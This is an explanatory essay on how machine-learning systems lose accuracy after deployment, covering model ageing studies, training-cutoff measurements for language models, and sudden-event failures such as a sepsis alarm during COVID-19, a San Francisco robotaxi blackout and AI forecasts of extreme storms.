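Articles about machine learning often say that 91% of models get worse with time. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which paired four standard types of model with each of 32 time series and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. The series covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. All the models predicted numbers from tables, and none processed language or images.

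For each pair, Vela and colleagues imitated 20,000 releases. They picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model dT days later. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the average of the squared errors. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as good as when it was new. To make the test fair, they only used pairs that predicted well at first, and series whose target values did not jump.

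The 91% is a share of 128 pairs that the researchers picked, so it isn't an estimate for models in use. Airports and stocks supply 26 of the 32 series, and these are far from independent because one storm delays flights at many airports and one crash moves most stocks. The share of pairs that degraded also doesn't measure the size of the harm. The degradation ranged from gradual to explosive, and some models kept almost the same error for several years. In other pairs, the typical error hardly rose but the spread between good and bad predictions widened, which an average can hide.

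Still, the experiment shows that the choice of model matters. On one series, a neural network worked well for a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear model trained and tested on the same data stayed accurate. This can happen when values move outside the range seen in training. A random forest, another of the four types, predicts by averaging values from its training data, so if it learned from a stock that traded between 95 and 105 dollars, it can never predict more than 105. Once the price reaches 130, its predictions are at least 25 dollars too low, whereas a linear model can follow the price upward.

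Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data, which can trigger it but not entirely explain it. They are right that the amount of drift does not determine the amount of harm. But a fixed model's average error can't change unless the distribution of the data does, so ageing requires some drift. Even a series without jumps in its target can drift slowly, or the relation between the inputs and the target can change.

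### A hospital model after nine years

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), Guo, Pfohl and colleagues trained neural networks on intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008–2010 and tested them on later groups of patients, up to 2017–2019. Four hours after admission, the networks had to predict death within a week, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection).

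Sepsis prediction worsened most, with AUROC falling by 0.090. Guo and colleagues illustrate the drop with a group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and an alarm that sounds whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%. On patients from the same period as its training data, the model misses four of the 11 cases and raises 25 false alarms. On patients from 2017–2019, it misses five and raises 32 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is correct falls from 22% to 16%.

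The share of patients with sepsis in the data also fell, from 12.7% to 10.6%, but this can't explain the lower AUROC. The AUROC compares patients who developed sepsis with those who did not, so pure label shift would leave it unchanged. The records themselves must have changed, perhaps because the patients, their treatment or the way staff recorded it changed. Guo and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

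Performance fell by no more than 0.090 on any task in this study, but by 0.18 on Wild-Time's prediction of hospital deaths, which used records from the same hospital. The inputs may explain the difference. The Wild-Time models received only codes for diagnoses and treatments, and US hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the diagnosis codes in October 2015, during the test period. Guo and colleagues also gave their models laboratory results, bedside measurements and prescriptions. If this explanation is correct, much of Wild-Time's drop came from the switch in diagnosis codes, which officials had announced years earlier.

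### Language models trained on a single year

Large language models normally train on text from many years at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the age of the text matters. To separate the years, Thomas and colleagues took three large collections of web pages, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and trained a new model with 411 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on each year of each collection. Every model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from about 8.2 billion tokens of text.

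Let L(s, t) be the loss of a model trained on year s when it predicts text from year t. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Text from some years is harder to predict for any model, so Thomas and colleagues report the excess loss,

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

which subtracts the loss of a model trained on the test year itself. An excess loss of 0.05, for example, would mean that the older model typically gives the right token e^(−0.05), or 95%, of the probability that the up-to-date model gives it.

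In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest between neighboring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. The loss was also larger when models were applied to later years, as released models always are, than to earlier ones. For example, a model trained on 2015 does worse on 2020 than a model trained on 2020 does on 2015. One likely reason is that old pages stay online, so a crawl (an automatic collection of web pages) from 2020 contains many pages from 2015 as well as later writing about that year, while a crawl from 2015 contains nothing about 2020.

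Part of the effect comes from a change in how the text was collected. In 2017 the organization behind the crawls widened its coverage, and the number of different websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Models trained on text from before and after that year therefore differ partly because the text came from different parts of the web. The models were also small, but Kocur cites earlier research that found the same kind of decline on text from after the training period and showed that making models larger did not remove it.

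### Stated and measured training cutoffs

Users need to know a model's training cutoff to judge which of its answers may be stale, but the obvious ways of finding it give conflicting dates. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured the cutoff from models' answers to questions about news events. A language model drew about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles published from 2021 to 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as when an actor died. They put these questions to 35 models without search access, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average score dropped.

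| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Date the model gave when asked | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

These models are all from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them, but the reasons for the disagreement remain. A model has no record of when its training ended. When it states a date, it predicts that date as it would any other text, and most text about language models concerns older ones. People also keep writing about an event for years, so the training data has relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. A developer's date can therefore be accurate and still mislead, because the model's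 knowledge fades before that date.

The early drops in the table are less certain. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have gone through separate phases of training. But 11 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all changed their training data at the same point in the period it covers. It seems more likely that the questions became harder from that point, or that the companies share a source that has less text from then on.

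A model's behaviour after its cutoff matters as much as the cutoff date. The instructions allowed the models to answer "I don't know". After their last measured drops, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions, GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%, and the smallest Gemma 3 model in the test declined 13%. A model that uses refusal as a fallback gives fewer false answers about recent events, even if it knows no more about them.

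### Expired facts

Many questions require recent knowledge but, unlike questions about yesterday's news, do not show it in their wording. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed intervention. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, after the model's measured cutoff. The model answered from older, less protective American thresholds and gave no sign that they might be out of date. The right answer also depends on where the workers live, which the question did not specify. Because the question does not look like one about current events, nothing obvious prompts the user or the model to check.

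Software interfaces, the commands through which programmers use other people's code, change in the same way. In April 2023, version 2.0 of pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, removed a command called `append` that programmers had used for years to add rows. A language model trained mostly on older code may still use it. This error is easy to notice because the program stops with a message. Changing what a command does without changing its name is more dangerous. If a payment service starts to expect amounts in cents instead of dollars, old code still runs but charges customers a hundredth of the price. Many companies keep old versions of a library for years, so the correct command depends on the user's deployment environment and is not always the newest one.

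Web agents use a language model to operate websites by clicking and typing, so they depend on pages that other people redesign without notice. Suppose that an agent needs 20 steps to book a trip, and that each step has a 1% chance per month of changing in a way that makes the agent fail. If the changes are independent, a task that worked at release still works a month later with probability 0.99^20, or 82%, and a year later with probability 0.99^240, or 9%. Real agents should do better, because they read each page afresh and can often find a button that has moved. They may do worse when a change alters the meaning of a step, such as when a site starts adding travel insurance unless the customer unticks a box. A test on saved copies of the old pages would miss these failures and keep giving the same score, because it holds the agent's surroundings fixed.

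Voting rules can change after a model is trained, and voters need the current rules before election day. Just before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong.

Some of a model's wrong answers about voting are outdated, such as a registration deadline that was correct in 2024. Others were never correct anywhere, or are correct only for a different state. Only the outdated answers result from ageing, so a test that counts all wrong answers together gives only an upper limit on the share that are outdated. Testers can separate the two kinds by checking each wrong answer against the rules for earlier elections. Developers need this distinction because newer information corrects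 an outdated deadline but may not correct an invented one.

### What live search repairs

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. This is the natural fix for outdated facts, because the chatbot can use an updated page instead of what it learned in training. It works well for a question like who won yesterday's election, which obviously needs a recent source and has an answer that many sites publish.

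However, the system has to recognize that the question needs a search, find a current page that applies to the user's case, and use that page over what the model learned in training. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, all three would succeed in 73% of cases (0.9³). Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may not recognize that a question depends on the date, as with the blood lead limit, and that search results may be incomplete. If a county website still shows last year's polling places, a system that does everything right will still give the wrong answer.

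Search supplies facts that somebody has written down. It does not change the model's parameters, so it does not update what the model absorbed without anyone stating it, such as which phrases are usual or which requests look suspicious. Search also does little for the other models in this section. A sepsis model, for example, would need information about how its hospital's patients have changed since 2010, which no web page provides. The remedy for those models is new training data, if the hospital has any with reliable labels.

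### Ageing or harder data

Scores do not always fall as the test date gets later. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on StreamingQA, a set of questions based on news articles, and both did better on questions about later years. On another task, which asks which paper a scientific passage cites, both did worse on later years. The rise on StreamingQA probably reflects how much text exists about each year. It shows that some periods are easier than others for the same model, even among years that its training covered. It is not evidence that a model's knowledge stays accurate after its training cutoff, because the news articles date from 2007 to 2020, long before GPT-5.6.

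*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with known cutoffs on 1,643 multi-step problems, which a language model had written from mathematics and physics papers that appeared between May 2023 and June 2025. Scores were on average 2.19 percentage points higher on problems from papers that came out after the cutoff. But when three of the models had to fill in words blanked out of the same papers' abstracts, all three did worse on abstracts from after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points.

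Both results make sense if remembering a text and working out an answer age differently. A theorem from 2025 follows from the same mathematics as one from 2023, so the skill of deriving it does not go out of date, but a model can only recall the wording of an abstract it has read. Zhang and colleagues were studying contamination, meaning test questions in the training data. Contamination is a second reason why scores can drop at the cutoff, even if the world has not changed, because the model had seen the answers to the earlier questions and scored too high on them. On multiple-choice questions about dated events in Wikipedia, scores did fall by 1.0 to 7.6 points for three older models. Rewording the questions shrank the decline for two of them and turned it into a gain for the third.

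The gain of 2.19 points is less certain than its confidence interval of 0.61 to 3.78 suggests. Zhang and colleagues treat the eight models' results in two subjects as 16 independent observations, but all the models in a subject answered the same problems. If the later papers yielded easier problems, all the models' scores would rise together, which could hide some ageing. Zhang and colleagues mention that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones.

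Later data can also be harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, returned to the yearbook portraits and found that boys and girls become more difficult to tell apart in later decades. To separate the two effects, they compare an old model with one trained on the later period itself. Write A(t, τ) for the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. The total drop then splits into two parts:

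A(t, t) − A(t, τ) = [A(t, t) − A(τ, τ)] + [A(τ, τ) − A(t, τ)].

The first bracket measures the change in difficulty, since it compares two models that are each up to date, and the second measures ageing. Excess loss in the single-year experiment measures the second bracket, so harder text can't explain that result. Difficulty does explain much of the drop in one portrait model's accuracy, which fell around 1970 from 99% on its own period to 77% on later ones. The old model kept about 90% of the accuracy of models trained on the later years, so those models must have scored only about 86%.

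The same calculation is possible for sepsis because Guo and colleagues also trained a model on patients from 2017–2019. That model missed four of the 11 sepsis cases and raised 23 false alarms.

| Errors per 100 cases | Old model, own period | Old model, later period | New model, later period | Rise from difficulty | Rise from ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits around 1970 | 1 | 23 | about 14 | about 13 | about 9 |
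| Sepsis | 29 | 37 | 27 | −2 | 10 |

More than half of the drop on the portraits came from harder data. For sepsis, the later patients were if anything slightly easier, and the whole increase came from ageing. Yao and colleagues had tried to rule out harder data as the cause of the drops in Wild-Time by also training on examples from both the earlier and the later years, and they attribute the drops to the change in distribution. That seems too strong, at least for the portraits.

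The split has weaknesses. The "about 90%" figure overstates how well the old portrait model held up, because guessing already gets half the portraits right. Above chance, the model kept 27 of about 36 points, or roughly three quarters. The split also depends on the new model being as good as the later data allow. A new model trained on only one year of examples will make extra errors, which the split will count as difficulty. Even by this measure, ageing was substantial on satellite images, where Iovine and colleagues trained a new model for each year. Under plain training, the old models kept only about 75% of the new models' accuracy.

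Both parts are equally harmful to people who rely on the predictions, but whoever repairs the model needs to distinguish them, because training on recent cases can remove only the part caused by ageing. In these examples, such training would have removed the whole rise in sepsis errors but only about 9 of the 22 additional errors on the portraits.

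## New events that arrive suddenly

Slow ageing usually shows up as a trend. Excess loss in the single-year language models grew smoothly with the distance between years, so a developer who had measured it for three years could make a fair guess about the fourth. No such trend precedes a sudden event. The day before a blackout, a robotaxi fleet's record looks much as it did a month earlier, and even a careful extrapolation from it will be wrong.

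An event also affects many cases at the same time, which makes errors correlated, so that one error is a sign that others are happening too. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis and each stalls on 1% of evenings. If the cars stall independently, about 10 stall on a typical evening, give or take 3, and the company will practically never see 50. Now suppose that the chance depends on the evening. On 99 evenings in 100 it is 0.5% for each car, and on the remaining one, when something happens to the whole city, it is 50.5%. The average is the same as before:

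0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50.5% = 1%.

But the company now has about five stalled cars on an ordinary evening and about 505 on the bad one. A crew that can tow 20 cars is more than it needs on most evenings but far too small for the bad one.

For n cars that each stall with average probability p, the variance of the number of stalled cars is

n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between two cars on the same evening. For independent cars ρ is zero. In this example it is 0.25, which raises the standard deviation from 3 cars to 50. The same bracket shows how little one evening reveals about the average rate, since 1,000 cars are then worth only 1,000 / [1 + 999 × 0.25], or about four, independent ones. Fifty evenings of testing would give the company 50,000 records. Yet there is a 61% chance (0.99^50) that none of them would come from a bad evening, and the company would then put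 the stall rate at about 0.5%.

### A sepsis alarm in the first weeks of COVID-19

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 in four health systems in different parts of the country for *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They applied the same threshold everywhere, allowed at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' timelines by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

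| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before the first case | 10,302 | 881 | 9 |
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9 |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9 |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11 |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15 |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21 |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23 |

Nothing in the eight weeks before the first case indicated the changes that followed. Between the third week before and the third week after, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so a nurse with the same number of patients as before would have received more than twice as many alerts. The University of Michigan, one of the four systems, switched the alerts off in April 2020 after its nurses reported that they were receiving too many.

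Alerts per patient rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and people who come in for a planned operation seldom have sepsis. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining patients would still have produced 953 alerts a day, or 14 per 100 patients. Losing patients cannot add alerts, so the other 410 a day must reflect a change in the patients themselves or in how staff measured and recorded them. Wong and colleagues point to sicker patients, which is probably the main reason.

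Wong and colleagues did not compare the alerts with diagnoses, so their study can't be used to determine whether the model had become less accurate. Suppose that 200 of the 953 daily alerts before the pandemic were correct. If sepsis then became more common and 600 of the 1,363 later alerts were correct, the share of correct alerts rose from 21% to 44%. If the number of correct alerts instead stayed at 200 and the rest were for feverish patients without sepsis, the share fell to 15%. The published counts fit both cases equally well. The bank in the fraud example has the same problem when it tries to infer the fraud rate from the number of alarms.

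Even correct alerts may have been less useful than before. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral. More alerts also arrived just as the wards were under strain. Both changes were in the model's surroundings, so a test of its accuracy would not account for them.

All 24 hospitals met the same disease in the same few weeks, so they are not 24 separate trials of how the model copes with a pandemic. With a different disease, alerts might have moved in another direction. The hospitals do give some information about differences in size, since alerts per patient generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones.

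### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. A developer who tested one car at one dark intersection would probably have seen no problem with this.

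Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes.

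An example with invented numbers for a very large fleet shows how quickly this can happen. If the staff can clear 200 requests a minute and 300 arrive, 3,000 are waiting after 30 minutes, and a new one takes 3,000 / 200 = 15 minutes to reach the front. At 190 requests a minute, the staff would have kept up and most cars would have waited only briefly, so a moderate increase in load can turn normal service into a jam. Even if arrivals then fall to 150 a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog, because they gain only 50 requests a minute. Every answer may still be right, in which case a test that scored only the answers would not detect the delay.

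Waymo's own backlog can't have been that long, because only 829 cars were in the area and a waiting car presumably sends no further requests. In a fleet of fixed size, the queue stops growing once enough cars are waiting. For example, if 800 cars each need a confirmation after every 10 minutes of driving, they send 80 requests a minute when all of them are moving. If staff can clear only 40 a minute, a queue forms. It stops growing when 400 cars are waiting, because the 400 still moving send exactly 40 requests a minute. Each waiting car then stands at an intersection for 10 minutes at a time. If the company adds another 400 cars, the number moving stays at 400 and the number waiting doubles.

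The size of the fleet therefore matters as much as how well each car drives. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmations during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adjusting them to its current scale. The company had changed its own deployment environment by adding cars, and the procedure stopped working.

The cars also stalled on a day when emergency services needed clear roads more than usual. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) put emergency calls that day at about 40% above average and calls to the fire department over 24 hours at 58% above average. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stalled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called the company's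 hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one of them stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo later blamed the surge in requests for the slow hotline as well as the stalled cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

These figures are rough. The 1,593 stops include some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and in over 96% of them the car drove on without anyone coming to move it. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents and thinks its busy staff left many unrecorded. SFMTA also says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped. A slowly clearing backlog could explain this, but so could cars stuck in traffic on their way back to the depot.

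Waymo called the circumstances a novel challenge, but Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said "This is not an edge case," because California loses power all the time (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, called the conditions unusual but foreseeable. Koopman saw no apparent software failure in the cars and called the incident an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025).

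The critics seem to be right. Waymo had planned for dark signals and for cars that need help, but it had apparently not compared the number of requests its whole fleet would send in a citywide outage with the number its staff could answer. It could have done so without knowing when the power would fail. Waymo has since arranged to tell its cars when a region has lost power, so that they ask for help less often, and to alert its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

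Some experts first suspected that the phone network had failed and cut the cars off from the staff. Waymo's account of overloaded staff is more detailed, but it is the company's own. A network failure would be worse, because the staff could not answer any requests and every car that sent one would stay where it was. Axios quotes Koopman's concern that the blackout was a preview of an earthquake, which could knock out the traffic signals and the phone network together.

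### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Unlike a blackout of that size, road construction is common, and Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes over seven months. The dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The remedy in a robotaxi recall can be a software update, so the cars need not go to a garage.

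| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways; by 29 June all have the new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
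| 9 November | Three cars enter an active construction zone |
| Mid-November | California bars the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway trips nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second closed-lane recall, for 4,488 cars, with no software fix yet |

The incidents were strongly correlated. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. This is expected when many cars run the same software, because a closure that confuses one will probably confuse the next. Human drivers make mistakes at closures too, but they differ in eyesight, habits and attention, so one driver's mistake is a weaker sign that the next driver will make it. The thirteen spring incidents may reflect only a few badly understood sites, so they are weaker evidence about closures in general than incidents at thirteen separate closures would have been.

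Waymo could argue that the failure was still unforeseen in November because the details had changed. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognize the closures and drove past the signs. In the Bay Area, they steered between the cones because they either missed the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company attributed the autumn incidents to "unusual circumstances". Each incident may well have been new if every combination of signs, cones and traffic counts as its own kind of event.

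But the cars had to do the same thing every time, which was to stay out of the closed lane or leave it safely. In that sense they met one kind of event, and Waymo knew about it by April at the latest. The timing of some closures could also have been known, since the filing describes those in Phoenix as planned in advance. After the June recall, the company's remedy included better ways to identify planned closures, as well as software that recognizes construction zones more reliably and slows the car when it may be in one.

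Waymo may not have foreseen that the remedy would be incomplete, but an earlier fix had given it reason not to treat this one as certain. Claims Journal reports that the regulator is examining whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and that most of the violations came after the company had announced the fix.

The June update may have helped even though eleven incidents followed in the autumn. Judging it would require knowing how many closures the cars met before and after the update, and how many they handled correctly. If they entered the wrong lane at one closure in 100 before the update and at one in 1,000 afterward, the update cut the error rate by 90%, but a large enough fleet would still have eleven incidents in six weeks. Counting miles instead of closures would not settle this, because most freeway miles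 contain no closure.

Waymo's overall safety record looks good. Rivers repeats the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But Rivers also quotes a statement by the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which concluded that the cars' freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones.

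Both can be true. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the eleven autumn incidents, so they would not count as crashes. Even serious accidents in closed lanes would hardly change the average. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 50. Ten more serious crashes in construction zones would lower the reduction from 95% to 94%. But a road crew needs to know how likely a car is to enter the lane where they are working, and an average over all the fleet's driving is almost no help in estimating that.

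But the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers ride with human drivers instead, and those drivers crash more often on freeways than robotaxis do. Whether it does depends on crash rates on freeways in particular, which the 95% figure does not give.

### Storms cut from the training data

Nobody can rerun a real event to see whether a system would have coped if its training data had included something similar. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison experimentally. It uses "gray swan" to mean weather that is physically possible but stronger and rarer than anything in the training data. The study used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast several days.

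Sun and colleagues trained versions of the model on weather data from 1979 to 2015 with different parts removed. Tropical cyclones are rated from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at the center. To remove roughly Categories 3 to 5, they deleted every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, about a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained another version after deleting a random quarter of the data from samples without such storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

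| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong tropical storms | About as good as with all the data |
| Strong storms throughout the tropics | Hardly any below 980 hectopascals |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific only | Every storm tested there intensified, but less accurately than with all the data |
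| Strong storms in the North Atlantic only | The same pattern for storms there |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Nearly all the forecasts from versions of the weather model trained on strong storms reached Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without them showed Lee weakening at first, then slowly strengthening to a moderate Category 3. When Sun and colleagues started this version from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken toward the strengths it had trained on. Nothing in the output indicated a problem, so a forecaster would have had no reason to distrust it.

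The problem did not show up in the usual scores either. The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Having less training data does not explain the problem, because another version was trained with a random quarter of the data missing. With that control, the experiment is stronger evidence about cause than any of the cases above, in which many things changed at once.

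Some knowledge did carry over between oceans. The version trained without strong storms from the Western Pacific predicted 3 of the 13 storms tested there about as well as the version trained on all the data. This is encouraging because about half of the strong tropical storms came from that region, which left far fewer examples for training, and because the model's inputs implicitly encode location.

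The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many cyclones at higher latitudes with equally low pressure, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical storms. Cyclones at higher latitudes get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from the heat that moisture releases as it condenses, and the two kinds differ in how their winds relate to their pressure. A developer who checked only whether the training data covered pressures below 970 hectopascals would have found that it did, and would have wrongly concluded that the model was prepared. The training data seems to need events that work in the same way as the new one. Physics helps identify such events for weather, but it is harder to say which past events work in the same way as a new kind of fraud.

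Sun and colleagues tested one model and one type of extreme weather, and newer models forecast tropical cyclones much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with a leading physics-based system, which calculates the weather from equations. The best AI model forecast the storm's position better than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, though it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model that also trained on a database of historical cyclones. On average, it could forecast path, strength and size at least a day further ahead than leading operational models with the same accuracy. AI models can now forecast strong storms, but these models all had strong storms in their training data, so their success doesn't show that a model can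 extrapolate to storms stronger than any it has learned from.

Record-breaking weather tests how forecasting models handle events outside their training data, though in a less controlled way than an experiment. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020 that were more extreme than anything in the training years for that place and month. Most of the AI models tested, which were from an earlier generation, had smaller average temperature errors than the physics-based forecast, and all had smaller average wind errors. On the records, however, the physics-based forecast was better at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions were loosely capped near the old record.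 The number of records (162,751 for heat in 2020 alone) overstates the evidence, since one heat wave sets records at many neighboring points.

The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same records, possibly because they were trained on the same historical data. A weather service that used a second model to check the first would therefore catch fewer of these errors than the models' average accuracy suggests. If two models each missed 20% of records independently, only 4% would be missed by both, but if they always missed the same records, the second model would catch none of the first one's misses.

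## Changing user behaviour

People can respond to the systems around them, whereas a hurricane takes the same path whatever a weather model predicts. Suppose a bank notices more small payments after it installs a fraud filter. Customers may have started buying coffee with their phones, for reasons unrelated to the filter. They may have learned that the filter holds up large transfers and started splitting their rent into two payments. Or thieves may be trying different amounts to find out what the filter lets through.

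All three changes could look the same in the bank's records, but they differ in how far a test before release could have covered them. The move to phones would have happened without the filter, so older payments may already show the trend. Customers split their rent to avoid the filter, so data from before its release cannot include that behaviour. The thieves look for payments that the filter gets wrong, so their changes target its errors.

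### ChatGPT's move from work to private life

ChatGPT is the best-documented case of users changing their behaviour largely for their own reasons. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. A language model then judged whether each message was probably part of paid work, so no person had to read it.

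| Messages per day (millions) | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 | 716 |
| Not work | 238 | 1,911 |
| Total | 451 | 2,627 |
| Share not related to work | 53% | 73% |

Work messages to ChatGPT more than tripled, but their share of the total fell because other messages grew eightfold. Technical help, such as programming and calculation, fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in a year, yet the number of such messages roughly doubled because total use grew so much.

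The share of messages sent privately rose mainly because existing users changed their behaviour, not because new kinds of users joined. People who joined later did send a larger share of their messages privately, but the share also rose among early users, and the curve for the earliest users stayed very close to the curve for everyone. A developer who tested a new model on messages the same people had sent a year earlier would have missed most of the change.

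OpenAI has since published a longer series. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample and restated the earlier months. Joining the two series would make private use appear to have fallen since June 2025. Both series leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and some of the missing work has probably moved to these. Either way, the mix of inputs has changed for anyone testing the consumer chatbot.

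The mix of ChatGPT users also changed. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of messages from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. Images and other media rose from 2.0% of messages to 8.8%.

OpenAI had a hand in some of this. Media use jumped in April 2025, when ChatGPT got a new image generator, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports a further rise after another image release a year later. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth in use among existing users partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering what the old ones could already do. The second process starts again with every new user. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the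 start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. (The number of tasks someone has ever tried can't fall, so the doubling is less impressive than it sounds.)

Invented error rates can illustrate how such a change affects a test result. Suppose the chatbot answers 2% of work messages and 6% of private ones badly, and that neither rate changes. The overall rate of bad answers is then 4.1% with the June 2024 mix of messages and 4.9% with the June 2025 mix, which is a modest case of covariate shift. Because use has also grown, the number of bad answers rises much more, from 18.5 million a day to 129 million. The count may matter more than the rate when failures are rare but serious.

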